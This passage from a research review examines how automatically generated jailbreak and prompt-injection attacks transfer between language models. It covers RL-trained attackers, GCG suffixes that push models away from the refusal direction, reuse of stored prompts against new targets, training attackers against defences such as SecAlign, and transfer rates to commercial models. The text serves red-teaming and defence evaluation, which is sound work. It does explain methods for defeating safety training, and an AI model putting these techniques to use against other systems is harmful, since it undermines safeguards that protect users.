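Shilov and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.3-70B give some evidence against a strong version of this idea. They trained one attacker against two targets, a HoS-protected copy of that model and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker had a 0.0% success rate on the protected copy during training, so it must have learned almost entirely from the smaller model. Its prompts still succeeded 71.6% of the time on the undefended Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Luna and gpt-oss-20b, neither of which is a Llama model, reached 76%, while a fixed attack from the benchmark reached 16%.

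Training against a related model therefore gave no visible advantage. But all the attackers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so even the one trained against OpenAI's models may have written prompts in a way that suits Llama. A weakness common to almost all language models would also produce these results, and unrelated models could share one because they are trained on much of the same web text.

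Shilov and colleagues trained HoS with SecAlign's data and training objective, so the two defences may share weaknesses. If they do, an attacker that had learned to beat SecAlign should do better against HoS than one trained on the undefended model. It succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the other attacker. But it also did better against GPT-5.6-Luna, so it may simply have been a stronger attacker.

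Chance differences between training runs complicate all these comparisons. Shilov and colleagues trained two attackers against the SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B, and their success rates in training were 53.6% and 87.2%. Most of the other training setups were run only once, so a gap of 10 or 20 points between two attackers may have little to do with the targets they trained on.

### A varied set of prompts

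As the previous section showed, a transfer rate that depends on a few groups of similar prompts fluctuates widely. Variety doesn't by itself raise the average. Suppose an attacker's prompts fall into $K$ equal groups, and each group independently has a probability $q$ of working on a new model. The expected transfer rate is $q$, however many groups there are. The chance that at least one group works is

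$$1 - (1-q)^K.$$

With $q = 0.2$, an attacker with one group has a 20% chance of finding anything that works, and an attacker with 20 groups has about a 99% chance. The REINFORCE attacker's single prompt, for example, worked on only one of ten new models.

Variety therefore matters a lot to a tester who wants to know whether a new model has any weakness. But variety alone doesn't explain why one attacker has a higher average transfer rate than another. The groups from the attacker with the higher rate must also be more likely to work.

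When an attacker model concentrates on its best-scoring prompt, that prompt's score should drop more on a new model. The high score probably comes partly from quirks of the source target, and that part will not carry over. The prompt may still transfer better than one with an average score, so a large drop is not a reason to discard it.

### What happens inside the target

Ball and colleagues looked for the causes of transfer in the target's internal activity. They used GCG, the gradient-based search mentioned earlier, to make 100 short nonsense suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models. They then attached each suffix to the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests on the same model, and a smaller part concerns transfer between models.

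Each layer of a model represents the input text as a vector of numbers. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that one direction among these vectors largely controls refusal. To find it, a researcher averages the vectors for many harmful requests and subtracts the average for many harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector $v$ to the model's internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing $v$ makes it refuse fewer harmful ones.

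Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves the model away from refusal:

$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request+suffix}}, v \rangle,$$

where $a$ is the model's vector at the end of the instruction and the angle brackets measure how far it points along $v$. If the value is 8 for the request alone and 3 with the suffix, the suffix has a push of 5. They also measured how strongly the request alone points towards refusal, and how far the suffix moves the vector in other directions.

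The push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. On the fourth, Vicuna-13B, the request's tendency to trigger refusal was a stronger predictor. On Qwen2.5-3B, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21, enough to raise a 5% chance to about 53% if the other measures were average. On Llama-3.2-1B, it multiplied the odds by only about 3, which would raise the same chance to about 13%. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

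The push again predicted success when suffixes were transferred from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B. From Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.2-1B, so few attacks worked that no measure had a statistically significant effect.

These results describe what a successful transfer looks like inside the target. They don't explain why a string optimised on Llama also moves Qwen away from refusal, which is the main puzzle about transfer between models. The push is also close to the outcome it predicts, because it describes the model's state just before answering, when a model that has moved far from refusal is already likely to comply.

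An experiment by Ball and colleagues gives some evidence that the push is a cause. They changed the GCG search to also reward a larger push, and tested the new suffixes on Llama-3.2-1B. At the best of the six weights they tried for this reward, the success rate over 40,000 combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but at two of the others it fell to about 1%. They tested the suffixes on the same model they had made them for, so the result doesn't show that the change would improve transfer to another model.

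Ball and colleagues also tested only suffixes, whereas a reinforcement-learned attacker usually writes the whole prompt. The push is then undefined, because there is no separate request to compare the prompt with. A tester could instead compare it with a plainly worded version of the same request, then check whether prompts with a large push on several open models also work on a new one.

### Does readability cause transfer?

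A readable prompt may transfer because any model that understands English can follow its framing, such as a harmful request presented as fiction. A string found by following one model's gradients depends on that model's exact weights, which no other model shares. As evidence, Lee and colleagues cite Meade and colleagues (2024), who found that GCG prompts optimised against one model did not transfer to others. AdvPrompter's readable suffixes also transferred better than its baselines' in most cases, but readability was not the only difference between the methods.

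Other results show that garbled text can transfer. Some of Ball and colleagues' nonsense suffixes worked on a model they had not been made for. Deng and colleagues' *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find short prompts that help language models with ordinary tasks such as classifying text. The best prompts were often ungrammatical, yet they also worked on other models, which shows that different models can respond to the same nonsense in similar ways. It does not show that nonsense will overcome the models' refusals, because the tasks were harmless and the prompts did not have to get past any safety training.

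*Learning to Inject* presents AutoInject, a method that trains a small attacker model to write suffixes for instructions hidden in outside text. One odd token pattern kept recurring among the suffixes that transferred. Suffixes containing it worked on up to 70 combinations of user task and attack goal on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model from another company. The paper traces the pattern to the examples in the attacker's own instructions, where the attacker had picked it up by accident.

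Safety training may even give unusual text an advantage. Developers mainly use readable requests to teach models to refuse, so a plainly worded attack resembles what every model has learned to refuse, while a strangely worded one may fall outside that training in many models. In Lee and colleagues' test, the attacker that transferred best was a smoothed one, and about half of its printed examples for safety-trained targets contained odd wording. Its results can't show whether odd wording helps or hurts transfer, because smoothing changed both success and variety and may have changed readability.

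Grammatical text can still be very unnatural. Shilov and colleagues trained their attackers with no KL penalty, and in the examples they print, the attacker trained against SecAlign wrote long English texts that repeat the same request many times. One is more than 3,000 characters long. This attacker also had some of the highest transfer rates in the study. Repetition or length may have helped, but the researchers did not vary either one.

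Strings optimised with one model's gradients often transfer badly to other models, plausibly because they depend on that model's weights. Reinforcement-learned attackers never use the target's gradients, and there is no good evidence that readability itself raises the transfer rate of their prompts.

### Reusing a search for a new target

A team testing a new model may not need to repeat the whole search. Lee and colleagues took the prompts stored from a search against Gemma-2b-it, rescored them on each new target, and retrained the starting attacker on those that worked. They needed only new harm scores, because the likelihood scores don't depend on the target. They did this for five new targets, three from the Gemma family and two from the Llama family, and report significantly higher success rates than when they used the original attacker's prompts unchanged.

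This works partly because the stored collection is much broader than the final attacker's output. It includes prompts that failed on the original target but may succeed on another. Similarly, Ball and colleagues found that some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Rescoring the roughly 320,000 stored prompts with five responses each would take about 1.6 million responses from the new target, as many as the original search took from the old one. It is less work than a new search because the attacker doesn't have to be trained. A tester could reduce the number of responses by collecting one per prompt first, since a single very low score is enough to rule a prompt out. If that eliminated 90% of the prompts, the total would fall to about 450,000.

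The method can only recover attacks that the first search produced. If nearly all of them fail against the new target, too few will be left to train on, and the team will need to run a new search.

### Choosing the training target

An attacker is hard to train against a well-defended target when it almost never succeeds, because identical failures give it nothing to learn from. RL-Hammer therefore trains the attacker against a hard target and an easy one together, so that it gets useful feedback before it can beat the hard target.

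The easy target doesn't help if the gap is too wide. Shilov and colleagues paired HoS with undefended gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows how often attackers beat HoS at the effort level they trained on.

| Reasoning effort | Success on HoS during training | Attacker trained on HoS | Attacker trained on SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
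| Low | 40.0% | 36% | 26% |
| Medium | 3.2% | 3% | 10% |

At low effort, the attacker succeeded often enough to learn, and training directly on HoS gave the best result. At medium effort, it succeeded on the easy target 98.4% of the time but hardly ever on HoS, and the attacker trained on SecAlign did better against HoS than the one trained on HoS itself. Shilov and colleagues suspect that rewards on HoS were too rare. This suggests training on the new target if a trial run succeeds reasonably often, and otherwise on a moderately defended relative. The evidence comes from single training runs, so this is only a starting point.

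*Learning to Inject* objects that a real attacker can rarely add a weaker model to the target's environment, though this matters less for developers, who control their own test environment. AutoInject instead uses another language model to judge whether each new suffix is more likely to succeed than the best one so far, which gives the attacker feedback even when both fail. Removing this comparison lowered the success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% on GPT-5-nano, the harder of two targets, but made little difference on GPT-4.1-nano.

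The paper also compares how well AutoInject and RL-Hammer transfer after training on GPT-5-nano. In a test that kept the attack goal fixed and varied the user's task, AutoInject succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 22.9% for RL-Hammer. On the other three models, both stayed below 8%. In a second test with new tasks and goals, AutoInject did significantly better than RL-Hammer on all four models that neither method had trained against.

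This second test used only the eight combinations mentioned earlier, so it is less convincing than its significance tests suggest. AutoInject's rate on Gemini-2.5-Flash was 55.8% here and 1.7% in the test with a fixed goal, so the rate depended heavily on the choice of tasks and goals. RL-Hammer did better on GPT-5-nano, its source target, but it succeeded only on the two banking combinations, which resembled its training tasks.

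The best training target may also depend on whether the attacker will later face new goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained attackers against Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b and Mixtral-8x22B, then tested them on goals from training and on new ones, such as producing malware. The attacker trained against Gemma did best in validation. It succeeded 85% of the time on goals from training, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 38% for the best attacker trained against Qwen and 21% for the untrained model.

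Choosing the attacker by its results on familiar goals would therefore have missed a better one for new goals. Longer training can cause the same problem. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. It makes sense to save attackers from several points in training and compare them on goals or models kept out of training.

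These figures are less informative about transfer to new models. The researchers tested every attacker on Qwen and Gemma, so only the one trained against Mixtral was tested on two new models. The paper shows that attacker's rates only in charts. Different judges scored the familiar and new goals, so the drop from 85% to 29% partly reflects how they counted success.

Training against several models at once should discourage an attacker from relying on the quirks of one, and GPT-Red was trained against a population of targets. But the result depends on how the rewards are combined. Suppose one prompt always works on two weak targets and never on a third, while another works 60% of the time on all three. Their average rewards are 0.67 and 0.60, so training on the average would favour the less general prompt. Rewarding the lowest of the three rates would favour the more general one, but it would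 also make rewards rare again. None of the experiments here compares one training target with several at the same total number of queries, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Transfer to newer models

Shilov and colleagues also sent prompts from attackers trained on gpt-oss-20b to models from other families and to the larger gpt-oss-120b. The table gives results for two of these attackers. Both trained at low reasoning effort, one against the undefended model and the other against the version with SecAlign.

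| New model | Low effort, undefended | Low effort, SecAlign | Medium effort, undefended | Medium effort, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69% | 59% | 72% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | not tested | not tested | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini (no effort setting) | – | – | 69% | 90% |
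| GPT-4o (no effort setting) | – | – | 11% | 43% |

The same 100 prompts from the SecAlign attacker succeeded 91% of the time on one Gemini model and never on another. Attacks learned on an open model can work on some recent commercial models, but a single average across models would leave out most of what a tester needs to know.

Reasoning effort can affect the attack success rate as much as the choice of model does. The rate against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 45% to 0% when the model reasoned more, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became more vulnerable to both attackers. Even on gpt-oss-20b, the source model, the success rate of the attacker trained without a defence fell from 98% at low effort to 47% at medium effort, though the SecAlign attacker's rate hardly changed. Testers should therefore report the effort setting with each transfer rate and try every setting that users can choose.

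The SecAlign attacker did better on all four models in the table where more than a few attacks worked at medium effort. This suggests that training against a defended model produces attacks that transfer more widely. But the two attackers also had different easy targets, Llama-3.1-8B for the undefended version and gpt-oss-20b for the SecAlign version, so the defence may not explain the difference.

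A transfer rate of zero can also understate how vulnerable a model is. No successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the attackers never adapted to these models. GPT-5.6-Luna had a transfer rate of 4% at low effort, but the attacker trained directly against it reached 40%. A model's usual behavior can also block an attack even if the model has no resistance to it. *Learning to Inject* reports that, in its own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting. A test that counts only immediate actions would score this as a failed attack.

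### Adapting instead of transferring

When a tester can query the new model, even a few rounds of feedback may help more than better transferred prompts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with no attack training to revise existing attacks on agents. The language model reads the earlier attacks and their scores, suggests why they failed and writes a new version. After six rounds, it returns the best one.

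Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four other methods, including RL-Hammer and PISmith, giving each the same number of trials against GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time and the next best method 23.1%. AutoDojo also had the highest success rate against most defences, but PISmith equalled it against one, and another method beat it against DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions.

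The comparison favours methods that need little feedback, because reinforcement learning usually takes thousands of trials and six rounds probably provide too few. In the same study, a fixed, handwritten attack succeeded at least 43% of the time on every category of user task when GPT-4o-mini had no defence, so the trained attackers did worse than an attack that needed no training. AutoDojo also started from existing attacks, including some generated by RL-Hammer. The result supports using a trained attacker to supply initial prompts and a general-purpose model to adapt them, but it doesn't show that training is useless when a team can run more queries.

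### An experiment that would isolate readability

To test whether readability itself affects transfer, a researcher needs two sets of prompts that differ almost only in readability. Each readable prompt should have a garbled version that makes the same request with the same tactic at a similar length. The two sets should succeed equally often on the source target and contain the same number of distinct attacks.

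The researcher could make these pairs by rewriting garbled prompts in plain language, or by reordering words in readable prompts or inserting odd ones, and keeping the damaged versions that still work. Each method has its own bias, since rewriting may add a new tactic and damage may remove part of the original one. If readable prompts transfer better in both sets of pairs, neither bias is likely to explain the difference.

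Matching prompts by their success rate on the source target takes many responses per prompt. If a prompt works half the time, its measured success rate over 20 responses has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so some pairs will match only by luck. After choosing the pairs, the researcher should collect new responses and check that the two sets still succeed equally often. People who don't know where the prompts came from should judge readability.

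The researcher would then send both sets to several new models from different makers, using the same judge and settings. Any filter that blocks high-perplexity text should be off at first. Otherwise, readable prompts could succeed more often just because the filter blocked the garbled ones.

If readability raises the transfer rate on a new model from 30% to 40%, a researcher would need about 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. This assumes that the outcomes within a pair are unrelated. Fewer pairs would be enough if the two versions tended to succeed or fail together. Each pair should represent a different attack. Kwon and colleagues' attacker found about 134 unique attacks in 1,024 prompts, so the researcher would probably need to combine prompts from several training runs, preferably against different source targets.
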